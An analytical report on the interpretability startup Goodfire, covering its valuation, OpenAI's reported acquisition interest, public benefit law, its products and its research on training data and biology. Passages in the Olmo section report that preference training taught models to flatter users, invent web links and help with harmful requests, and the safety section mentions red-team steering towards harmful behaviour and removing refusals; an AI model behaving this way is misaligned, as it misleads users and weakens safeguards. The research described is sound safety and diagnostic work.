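The usual terms of venture investment strengthen the preference for large outcomes. Investors normally hold preferred shares. If the company is sold, they can either take their original money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage. Goodfire has not published its terms, but if they are standard and it sold for $500 million, the Series B investors would take back their $150 million, because their 12% share would be worth only $60 million. They would receive the same $150 million at any price from a little over $200 million to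 $1.25 billion. Since a higher price within that range would earn them nothing more, they have a reason to prefer risky plans that might pay off enormously. Founders and employees have more to gain from a moderate sale, because they would receive most of each extra dollar in that range.

### What $1.25 billion requires

If $1.25 billion is the post-money valuation, the $150 million bought 12% of Goodfire. B Capital and the other participants in the round share that 12%. Goodfire will probably raise more money before anyone can sell, and the new shares will shrink everyone's percentage, an effect called dilution. Assume that dilution takes away a fifth of the stake, leaving 9.6%, and that the investors want five times their money. Then, in millions of dollars,

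$$\text{price needed} = \frac{\text{multiple} \times \text{investment}}{\text{share bought} \times (1 - \text{dilution})} = \frac{5 \times 150}{0.12 \times 0.8} \approx 7{,}800$$

So Goodfire would have to be sold or go public at a value of about $7.8 billion. If $1.25 billion was the value before the new money, the investors would own less of the company and the required value would rise to $8.75 billion.

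A buyer who values the company by its sales might pay ten to twenty times annual revenue, a generous range that usually goes with fast growth. The revenue Goodfire needs depends heavily on that multiple and on how ambitious its investors are:

| Return wanted | Price needed | Annual revenue, if buyers pay 20 times | Annual revenue, if buyers pay 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $4.7 billion | $235 million | $470 million |
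| 5 times | $7.8 billion | $390 million | $780 million |
| 10 times | $15.6 billion | $780 million | $1.6 billion |

A return of five times the investment over seven years is about 26% a year, which seems reasonable for an investment that could easily fail. Three times over the same period is about 17% a year. Professional investors would probably consider the result in the middle row good but not spectacular.

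Goodfire was never likely to justify its valuation by charging researchers for tokens. In August 2025, Contrary Research reported that Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger of its two main models and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the service at that limit nonstop for a year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed some 7,800 such customers to earn $390 million. Large customers can presumably negotiate higher limits, and Contrary Research also says that usage was nearly tripling every month, although it gives no starting figure. Even so, Goodfire needed large contracts, a much broader product, or a buyer who cared about something other than revenue.

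The target is harder to reach than market forecasts suggest. Contrary Research forecasts a market of about $25 billion for "explainable AI" in 2030, of which Goodfire would need only 2% to 3%. But that category covers a wide range of software for auditing and documenting automated decisions. Much of it is the compliance work that Ho says Goodfire is not doing, and most of it doesn't involve reading a model's activations. It is still unclear whether companies will pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for interpretability in the narrow sense.

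Recent sales of companies in related businesses provide another comparison. In March 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy Weights & Biases, Erlich's former employer, for a reported price of about $1.7 billion. Palo Alto Networks reportedly paid $650 million to $700 million for Protect AI, which looks for security flaws in AI systems, and Check Point reportedly paid around $300 million for Lakera, which filters attacks on language models. F5 announced a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI, which does similar work. In March 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses, for an undisclosed price. Promptfoo's last funding round had reportedly valued it at about $86 million.

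Measured against these sales, the Series B was expensive. Weights & Biases had been selling software since 2017 and had a large base of users. A sale of Goodfire at the same price would have earned the Series B investors about 36% before any dilution. To earn five times their money, they need Goodfire to be worth more than four times what Weights & Biases sold for. So B Capital must have given real weight to the possibility that Goodfire becomes more than an ordinary success in AI monitoring, by changing how people build models, producing valuable scientific discoveries, or becoming something that an AI developer badly wants to own.

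### OpenAI's interest

In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the conversations, which followed that summer's security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes OpenAI as rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire therefore seems to have come from an urgent practical problem.

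OpenAI was considering paying billions of dollars for Goodfire. The two companies discussed a partnership as well as an acquisition, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Menlo credits Cammarata with starting OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

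It is unclear why the talks did not lead to an acquisition. Price is an obvious guess. Other guesses are that OpenAI decided a partnership would give it most of the help it needed for much less money, or that Goodfire's founders wanted to stay independent. Anthropic's stake would have made a sale to its main rival awkward, but if the stake was as small as AIM Research reports, Anthropic could hardly have blocked a sale with its votes alone.

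At $5 billion, the 12% bought in February would have been worth $600 million, four times its cost, provided Goodfire had issued no more shares since. Four times in nine months is a far better annual return than five times in seven years, and many funds would accept it. Others might refuse, because a fund needs large sums from its few winners, and investors who believe Goodfire could one day be worth $50 billion would be giving up most of the profit they hope for. The price was also only under discussion, and companies explore many purchases they never make.

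At ten to twenty times revenue, a $5 billion company would need annual sales of $250 million to $500 million. Goodfire was about two years old and said in its Series B announcement that it worked "deeply and selectively" with partners, so its sales were probably far lower. OpenAI presumably wanted to get its researchers and methods quickly. If so, Goodfire's investors may need only one very rich buyer rather than thousands of customers.

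That possibility is partly good for research. An AI developer that wants to find out why its model broke into a computer system can use a deep understanding of the model, so a company that hopes to be bought by such a developer has a commercial reason to hire excellent researchers and let them work on hard problems. But the most likely buyers are the developers whose models an outside organisation might be expected to check, so the investors could get their best return from a sale that ends Goodfire's independence.

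A developer could also get much of what it wants without buying the company. Contrary Research lists this among the main risks to Goodfire, because AI developers can build their own interpretability teams and large technology companies often hire a startup's key people without acquiring it. If Altman was most interested in one researcher's work, a job offer would have been far cheaper than $5 billion. Investors cannot own a company's researchers, so a research startup is a riskier investment than one whose value lies in a product.

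### What public benefit status can prevent

Goodfire has not said in its funding announcements which state it is incorporated in as a public benefit corporation, but Delaware is by far the most likely. Most American companies with venture investors are incorporated there. In California, where Goodfire has its office, a "public benefit corporation" is a type of nonprofit.

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its founding document. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. A decision satisfies this duty if the directors informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and chose something that some person of sound judgment would approve. Nearly any serious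 business decision can meet that standard.

The company must also send its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted the benefit. It doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, unless its founding document or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balance, which rules out customers, safety researchers, the public and employees without enough shares. (In a company listed on a major stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.) At Goodfire's Series B valuation, 2% was worth $25 million. Anthropic probably could not sue alone. If it put in $1 million, it supplied 2% of the money in a round that bought only part of the company, so its direct stake must be well below 2%.

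This leaves enforcement mainly to the founders and the venture funds. Of all the shareholders, the funds have the least reason to complain that the company focuses too much on profit, and investors who lead rounds often sit on the board, as Das does. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company sets a higher threshold. Apollo's arrangement is stronger on paper because it gives board seats to independent directors who are allowed to put the mission first and do not stand to gain from the shares.

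Public benefit status is more useful as a legal defense for directors who already want to protect the mission. When the board of an ordinary Delaware company decides to sell control for cash, courts expect it to seek the best price it can reasonably get, under a rule from the 1986 *Revlon* case. The directors of a public benefit corporation can more easily accept a lower offer from a buyer they trust, or reject a high one because they object to the buyer's plans for the company. Investors would find it hard to win a lawsuit over such a refusal. They might have other ways to influence the decision, since venture contracts often let a majority of investors block or force a sale, and investors can decline to fund the next round.

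If OpenAI had offered to buy Goodfire, the law would have left the decision largely to Goodfire's directors. They could have refused on the grounds that interpretability needs a home outside the big AI developers, or accepted on the grounds that their methods would do most good inside a company with dangerous models and an immediate need to understand them. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court would probably have respected either. But once OpenAI had bought all the shares, it would have been the only shareholder, and so the only one with the right to sue over Goodfire's public benefit.

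## What do customers buy from Goodfire, and does it beat simpler methods?

Goodfire has sold two products, Ember and Silico, along with its researchers' time. Ember let developers look up features inside open models and use them to steer the models. Silico is an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's own model. Whether any of this beats simpler methods depends on the job. Steering usually works less well than a plain written instruction. Probes work well, but so do some cheaper classifiers. Goodfire's best evidence that it can beat simpler methods comes from tracing a model's bad behaviour to the training data that caused it.

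### Ember

In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* introduced a preview, a chat window for Llama 3 8B that used a sparse autoencoder. Balsam, Deng and colleagues (2024) announced the full product in *Goodfire Ember* on 23 December. The product gave developers online access to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with the models' features already extracted and named.

To find the relevant features, a developer could search by name, describe the behaviour they wanted and let Ember pick the features, or supply a set of good example chats and a set of bad ones and get back the features that best separated them. They could then turn those features up or down, which changed the model's answers immediately, without retraining. In one demonstration that Contrary Research describes, Goodfire turned down the features for fame and celebrity relationships, and the model could then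 say little more about Brad Pitt than that he was "a very interesting character". Developers could also read features without changing them, for instance to switch to a longer set of coding instructions when a feature showed that a user was asking for code.

Most of Ember's users seem to have been researchers. More than 200 people in 15 countries tried Goodfire's tools at a hackathon a month before the launch, and by August 2025 hundreds were using Ember for interpretability research. Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for both Llama models in January 2025, according to its blog's list of posts. After that, anyone with enough computing power could do much of the same work without Ember, so paying users were mostly buying hosting and convenience.

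It is unclear whether Goodfire still sells Ember. In March 2026, Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* still ended with an invitation to enquire about Ember. By August, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, referred to the Ember demo as being from "back in the day".

Balsam also explained why Ember's steering was unreliable. Turning a feature up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model produce gibberish. Only a narrow range in between worked, and many features had no such range. Goodfire now thinks the cause is geometric. Ordinary steering moves a model's activations in a straight line, but language models seem to arrange some concepts along curves, such as the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the point halfway between Monday and Friday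 on a straight line is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves, and it corresponds to no day. The model has rarely or never produced activations like that, so its behaviour is unpredictable. According to Balsam, following the curve works much better, including in protein models, where straight-line steering had long failed.

### Steering against a plain instruction

The obvious alternative to turning up a friendliness feature is to ask the model to be friendly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) appeared a month after Ember and compared the two approaches directly. The researchers took 500 concepts and tried to make two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work each concept into their answers to unrelated requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it still answered the request ($r$)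 and whether it read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer that is full of the concept but makes no sense therefore gets nothing.

Prompting scored about 0.89 on average, the best fine-tuning method scored 0.74, and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.17. Even a simple steering direction, found by subtracting averages as in *SALT*, scored higher than the sparse autoencoders, at 0.24.

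*AxBench* also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the subtraction method scored about 0.94 and the sparse autoencoders about 0.70. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, instead of relying on the feature's published name, the sparse autoencoders scored about 0.92. This suggests that much of their problem with detection came from mislabelled features, but choosing features this way did not improve steering.

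These were Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, not Goodfire's, so *AxBench* did not test Ember itself. Still, the gap is so large that Goodfire would have needed far better features to close it, and Ember's sweet-spot problem suggests that it did not have them. (One of the *AxBench* researchers, Atticus Geiger, later co-wrote Goodfire's main paper on the Olmo models.)

Later work improved the results for steering but did not reverse the overall finding. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often different from those that put it into the output. Selecting the output features made steering two to three times as effective, about as good as some methods that need labelled data. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by several of the *AxBench*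 researchers, introduced a better way to train steering directions. This narrowed the gap with prompting and had an advantage when the aim was to suppress a concept. Users can often get a model to ignore a written instruction, but the same tricks worked much less well against steering.

That advantage matters for safety, but most of Ember's customers could have written a better prompt instead. Balsam now seems to agree that steering is a poor product. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "steering is cheating as a solution", because it proves that researchers have found a mechanism but doesn't produce a better model.

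### The Rakuten filter

Rakuten's filter for personal data is the best-documented customer purchase from Goodfire. Staff from both companies built it together using Ember. It reads a model's activations but doesn't steer the model, so the steering results in *AxBench* don't apply to it.

Goodfire trained the sparse autoencoder on ordinary web text in English and Japanese, and the probes on synthetic messages written by a language model. It tried several kinds of classifier on the raw activations and on the sparse autoencoder's features, and kept the best for each. It then tested them on synthetic messages like those in training, on synthetic messages adjusted to look more like Rakuten's, and on real messages. Only the classifiers using the features still performed well on the real messages.

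Goodfire estimated that its filter cost a tenth as much to run as a prompted GPT-5 Mini and one five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. (The customer page gives a range of 15 to 500 times cheaper, without explaining the difference.) The filter is cheaper mainly because it uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that does not have to write an answer, so a plain probe on the same model would save just as much.

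The more relevant competitor is DeBERTa, the smaller model that Goodfire trained directly for the task. Goodfire counted an exact match when a filter marked precisely the right words in an item, such as an address, and a partial match when it marked at least half of them. DeBERTa tied with Goodfire's filter on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, so it less often missed most of an address or a name. Since Rakuten cared most about avoiding misses, this result is awkward for Goodfire. The published cost comparison omits DeBERTa, but a model that small would presumably be cheap to run too.

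Goodfire addresses the question of why anyone would choose its probes over a fine-tuned model, and answers that in some contexts "you shouldn't!" It argues that probes are more flexible. Once a company runs Llama alongside its main model, it can add a probe for medical details or abusive language at almost no extra cost, and the existing probes keep working unchanged. With DeBERTa, it would have to retrain the model and check that nothing had got worse, or run another model. This is a good argument for a customer with dozens of rules to enforce, but Rakuten's filter enforced only one.

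Even the finding that features beat raw activations is unusual. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a similar problem in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. A plain linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. No single sparse autoencoder feature could recognise harmful intent well even on the training data. A probe that combined about 20 features learned the training data well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the sparse autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team then gave this line of research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025)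 tested probes on 113 datasets, including cases with scarce or mislabelled data, and also found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders.

Goodfire knew about both results and was surprised by its own. It suggests several explanations. The gap between made-up and real messages may have been unusually large. Its sparse autoencoder had 8 features for every activation, where most earlier work used 32, and this may have kept concepts from splitting into fragments. It was also classifying single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama handles poorly. On English alone, the features did not beat the raw activations. These explanations are all plausible, but nobody outside the two companies can check them on Rakuten's private messages. For now, it makes sense for a customer to try a plain probe first, and to expect features to help only when the training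 data looks very different from the data the classifier will run on.

### Tracing bad behaviour in Olmo

Ai2 releases its Olmo models with their training data, training recipes and copies of each model saved during training, so researchers can change one part of the data, retrain, and see what happens. Ai2's September 2026 account describes work that Goodfire released in June, after a smaller study of an older model, OLMo 2.

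Both studies concern preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to produce answers more like the preferred ones. This stage had a bad side effect on OLMo 2 7B, which had previously refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request, but it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

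Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how two researchers, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, looked for the responsible examples. They collected 150 prompts on which the behaviour had changed, and averaged the model's activations over each answer, written $\bar{a}$. The change in behaviour is then a direction,

$$b = \text{mean}\left[\bar{a}(\text{new answer}) - \bar{a}(\text{old answer})\right]$$

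and each training pair $i$ has a direction of its own,

$$d_i = \bar{a}(\text{preferred}_i) - \bar{a}(\text{rejected}_i)$$

The more closely $d_i$ aligns with $b$, the more that pair probably contributed to the model's new behaviour. Most of the highest-ranked pairs were answers to requests for crude or sexual comedy about real people or fictional characters, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

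Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful answers by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, following instructions or needless refusals. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced the model's mathematical ability. The bluntest method worked best. Removing everything written by the worst four of the twenty AI models that had produced the dataset's answers cut harmful answers by 84%, again with no loss in mathematics.

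This study compared the activation method with serious alternatives. With the most pairs removed, it beat both a language model that rated how toxic each answer was and an established gradient-based method, which estimates how each example changes the model's parameters. The alternatives did better with the fewest pairs removed. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. But these prices leave out the cost of building the probe. To find its 150 prompts, Goodfire started with 8,000 and generated 400 answers to each, about 3.2 million in all, which GPT-5 Mini then scored. That probably cost more than the method saved, although a smaller search might have worked.

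The method also uses no sparse autoencoder. It is the same subtraction that did well in *AxBench*. But somebody has to notice the bad behaviour before the method can be applied.

The June study, Loeffler, Bergen and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find bad lessons before training. The researchers passed Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs, through a model and a sparse autoencoder. They grouped together features that tend to occur together, and grouped the training pairs by topic. For every combination, they then calculated

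$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

where $u$ is how much more a group of features appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, averaged inside a topic and over the rest of the data. A large positive value for features about refusing, among prompts asking for ordinary advice, would warn that training is about to make the model refuse harmless requests.

When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how its features changed. Predictions tied to specific kinds of prompt explained 58%, a lower figure that is less surprising given that such a group often makes up only 0.1% of the data. The 90% figure covers only changes in features, measured on prompts taken from Dolci itself, so it doesn't mean that Goodfire can predict nine out of ten behaviours that a user would notice.

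Still, the search turned up behaviors few people would have thought to test for. Training on Dolci taught models to flatter users who propose nonsensical physics, to give invented web links when asked about sensitive topics, and to write enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It also made several models more likely to help with harmful requests. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a separate analysis of Olmo's training, likewise found that preference training made the model less safe. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, argues that this approach is better than having a language model read the dataset, because the language model has to guess what training will teach. The study's main experiments did not test this claim, though it may be right.

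This use does suit sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Nobody at Ai2 was looking for dead fish, so they had no reason to train a classifier for them, whereas Rakuten could train one because it knew it was looking for names and addresses.

### Which fixes worked

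Loeffler and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model learning something its data would otherwise teach. They began by planting problems of their own, one of which was a habit of mentioning goblins. After they altered about 5% of the training prompts, goblins appeared in roughly half of the model's answers to standard test questions. All four fixes reduced the habit. They did less well on problems that occurred naturally:

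| Fix | What it does | Result on natural problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Data filtering** | Removes examples, or single words, that carry the unwanted lesson | Very good for excess formatting; can block a lesson but not teach the opposite |
| **Reward shaping** | Subtracts points when an answer shows the unwanted concept | Very good for formatting, and the most reliable for restoring refusals |
| **Activation steering** | Supplies the concept artificially during training, so the model need not learn it | Weaker, and needed redesigning before it helped with refusals |
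| **Inoculation prompting** | Asks for the bad behaviour during training, then drops the request | No consistent improvement in refusals |

In reward shaping, the ordinary reward $r$ becomes

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With the sign reversed, the same formula encourages a concept. This trains a model against a reading of activations, which has risks of its own.

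How much general ability the model lost depended on the problem. For formatting problems such as too much bold text, filtering words and reward shaping returned the model to roughly its earlier habits with little loss on Ai2's standard capability tests. For harmful requests, reward shaping raised refusals fairly consistently across four models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the models kept much of the ability they had gained from preference training. Making a model more playful reduced its ability more, and the loss grew steadily as $\lambda$ rose. For general sycophancy, a larger penalty eventually damaged the model's abilities without making it any less sycophantic than it was before preference training.

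Precision was a problem in almost every case. When the researchers targeted bold text, emojis and tables often declined too, because the classifier had learned to recognise fancy formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting.

The strange, narrow behaviours were the hardest to fix. The researchers tried to reduce four of them, but only invented links became less common by a statistically reliable amount, and they were not eliminated. Filtering out the fish stories did not stop the model from writing them more often, probably because the data from an earlier stage of training contained many more. So Goodfire is better at finding such problems than at fixing them, as it admits. Finding them is still useful, because a developer who knows about a problem can rewrite the data by hand.

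### Silico

Goodfire built these methods into Silico, which it introduced in April 2026. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire pitched Silico to companies that train or fine-tune their own models, offering to show what drives a model's predictions, check it for flaws in training, find the causes of failures and change its behaviour. At first, customers had to request access, but by August they could also subscribe for $1,000 a month per user.

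A user gives Silico a question, such as why a model invents web links. The agent proposes experiments, runs them on rented computers or the customer's own, and returns the results with the code so the user can check them. A subscription covers five to ten experiments a week. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam compared the user to a professor supervising a hundred graduate students. He also said Goodfire had reproduced its data-debugging results on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with trillions of parameters, so the method is not limited to small models like Llama 3.1 8B.

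Early users had varied aims. Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, used Silico to look for ways to reduce a model's memory use. Prime Intellect used it to automate post-training, the stage that includes preference training. Another user's model had started beginning every answer with the same word during a training run, and the user fixed this by finding the cause and editing the model's parameters directly. Cameron Berg, an independent researcher, studied whether models can tell when someone has inserted a concept into their activations. Only some of this is interpretability, and Balsam describes Silico as a fairly general tool for machine-learning research.

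The simpler alternative is therefore now a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, with some free interpretability software, rather than a prompt or a small classifier. Silico runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire adds detailed instructions written by its researchers and infrastructure for working with huge models. Balsam says users notice better "research taste" than in other tools, but also that Goodfire still hopes to find ways to measure the difference. Until someone tests Silico and a general agent on the same research questions, the case for paying $1,000 a month rests mainly on users' impressions. As general agents improve, they may need less of Goodfire's guidance.

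### What the products suggest about demand

Goodfire sells both self-service products and custom work done closely with model builders. It was already doing custom work in 2024, when its staff began building Rakuten's filter, and it has returned to self-service with Silico. This order of events doesn't support the idea that it moved from self-service to custom work because it found too few buyers. Some large companies pay seven-figure sums for projects in which Goodfire's researchers work alongside the companies' own staff, and Balsam expects those projects to continue.

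Goodfire's target customer has changed. Ember was for people who wanted to adjust somebody else's model, and prompting gave them a free alternative. Silico is for people who train models. They own the data and the parameters, and a failed training run can cost them far more than a subscription. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* suggests that interpretability can beat the alternatives for some of their problems. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, describes post-training as the company's "first big wedge" into the market.

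There are also far fewer of these customers. At $12,000 a year, Goodfire would need 32,500 subscribers to reach the $390 million in revenue that could give its latest investors five times their money, which is a lot for a product aimed at people who train models for a living. About 200 projects at $2 million each would bring in the same amount. Balsam said that Goodfire was not making significant money on subscriptions at their current price, so for now they look more like a way to win users and improve the product than the main business. High demand for Goodfire's researchers is good for the company, but it is weaker evidence that customers want its software.

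The largest AI developers may not need either. Balsam says nearly all of them, except perhaps OpenAI, already use probes to catch misuse. This is the strongest sign that an interpretability method is commercially useful, but these companies mostly built their probes themselves.

### The same tools for safety

Safety researchers can use several of Goodfire's products with little alteration. The security company Haize Labs used Ember to steer models towards harmful behaviour and find weaknesses that ordinary prompts might miss. But selling Ember to the public conflicted with using it for audits, because Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content before launch, and auditors would want those features. Safety researchers could ask for access to them. Silico also has safeguards, and Goodfire is willing to let users remove a small model's tendency to refuse, but not a very large model's.

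Finding the cause of bad behaviour is the commercial work that transfers best to safety. If a model starts helping with harmful requests, its developer can use the same method to find the training examples responsible, whether it worries about its reputation or about catastrophe. Searching a dataset for unintended lessons is also a kind of audit that can be done before a dangerous model exists. This supports Hobbhahn's hope that commercial work will carry over to safety.

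It is much less certain that this would transfer to deception, because hidden aims don't show in a model's answers the way harmful compliance and goblins do. Fixing the data would also be harder if the behaviour came from many stages of training, as the fish stories apparently did.

The other limit is access to training materials. Goodfire could trace Olmo's behaviour because Ai2 publishes all of them, and Ai2 appears in this work as a supplier of open models rather than a paying customer. The leading AI developers publish neither their preference data nor their intermediate models, so only they, or outsiders they give access to, can use these tools to find out what their training has taught their models.

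## Why does an interpretability company work on biology?

A model trained on scientific data may have learned something that no scientist knows, and interpretability might get it out. That is the commercial idea behind Goodfire's work on biology, and part of what attracted its investors. There is a precedent in chess, where, according to Goodfire's Series B announcement, McGrath and other researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

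A chatbot is a less promising place to look for discoveries than a model of DNA. The chatbot learned from text that people wrote, so people already have words for most of the concepts inside it, and a user can usually find out what it has learned by asking. A DNA model reads and writes long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, which even specialists struggle to interpret. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, an account of the company's first biology project, points out that nobody can prompt such a model for the behaviour they want. Users can show it examples written in DNA, but they can't give it instructions in English. This matters commercially because prompting was the free alternative that made Ember hard to sell. Biologists can still use probes and ordinary statistics, though, and both are strong competitors.

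### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some pieces carry methyl groups, chemical tags that affect which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente, an AI company that studies brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token is a letter or a tag. The company then added a classifier that predicts whether a person has Alzheimer's disease by combining Pleiades' activations across many pieces of DNA from that person's blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had a diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex.

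The classifier worked well, but Prima Mente didn't know which signals it was using. There were thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), and laboratory time was scarce. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the company's researchers joined Prima Mente's team to narrow the list.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes the method. Probes on Pleiades' activations predicted each fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were much less accurate about where in the genome it came from. Since a probe can't show which information a model uses, the researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance,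 and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on it.

The result has a plausible biological explanation. DNA winds around clusters of protein, and a fragment that covers one cluster plus the linking stretch beside it is about 167 letters long. An excess of shorter fragments could mean that the packing had gone wrong. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths as a way to detect tumours early, so the "novel class" of biomarker is new to Alzheimer's research but not to medicine.

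Goodfire next built a simpler test that doesn't need Pleiades at all. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It resampled the training data 100 times, kept the 11 candidates that its procedure selected at least 90 times, and combined them with logistic regression, a standard way of turning several measurements into one probability. Then it tried the result on 25 people from a separate study. The score is

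$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of a random patient} > \text{score of a random healthy person})$$

so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the test measures | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragment length** | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| **Methylation** | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| **Which cells the DNA came from** | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| **All three** | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the fragment-length test could be excellent or barely better than chance. Fragment length probably generalises better than methylation, but their intervals overlap heavily, so the sample is too small to settle it. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's data. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a classifier can also fail on new data because another laboratory collected it differently.

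It is also unclear how much the discovery needed interpretability. Goodfire ran methylation through the same selection procedure for comparison, and anyone familiar with the cancer research could have done that for fragment length without examining the internals of Pleiades. The internals gave Goodfire a reason to try fragment length first. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems right, and it could be valuable to a company with thousands of candidates and one laboratory. The Series B announcement went much further, calling the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. That claim is premature because the test's interval starts at 0.56.

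Researchers still have to repeat the result in larger and more varied groups, and find out whether fragment length reflects the disease or differences in how the samples were collected. Goodfire says larger studies and laboratory work are under way. A successful test would also face competition. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) notes that the FDA had cleared no such test before May 2025 and four by September 2026. The tests from Fujirebio and from Roche and Eli Lilly measure proteins associated with the disease, so a DNA test would have to provide information that those tests don't.

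### Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants

A doctor who sequences the genome of a child with a rare disease will find many variants, places where the child's DNA differs from the usual sequence. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, but for about 2 million of them, nobody knows whether they are harmful. In September 2025, Goodfire announced a collaboration on such problems with the Mayo Clinic, an American nonprofit hospital group. In April 2026, the two released EVEE, a free website that predicts the effect of every variant in ClinVar and gives an explanation on request.

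EVEE relies on Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA from all kinds of living things. As Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes, the researchers run Evo 2 on the usual sequence and on the variant, then subtract one set of activations from the other. Call the difference at position $t$ in the sequence $d_t$. Most researchers would average these differences, which blurs them together. Goodfire computes something closer to

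$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t d_t^{\top}$$

which is a table of the changes that tend to occur together. A probe then reads the table and predicts whether the variant causes disease.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, in *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, report that their probe scored an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were absent from its training. These scores are so high partly because some kinds of variant, such as those that cut a protein short, are usually harmful and others are usually harmless, so a classifier can do well on a mixture just by recognising the kind. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a study of farm animals in which Evo 2 scored 0.921 on mixed variants but 0.844 when researchers compared variants of the same kind. Pearce and colleagues found that their probe also outperformed other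 methods within separate kinds, so the mixture doesn't explain its whole lead.

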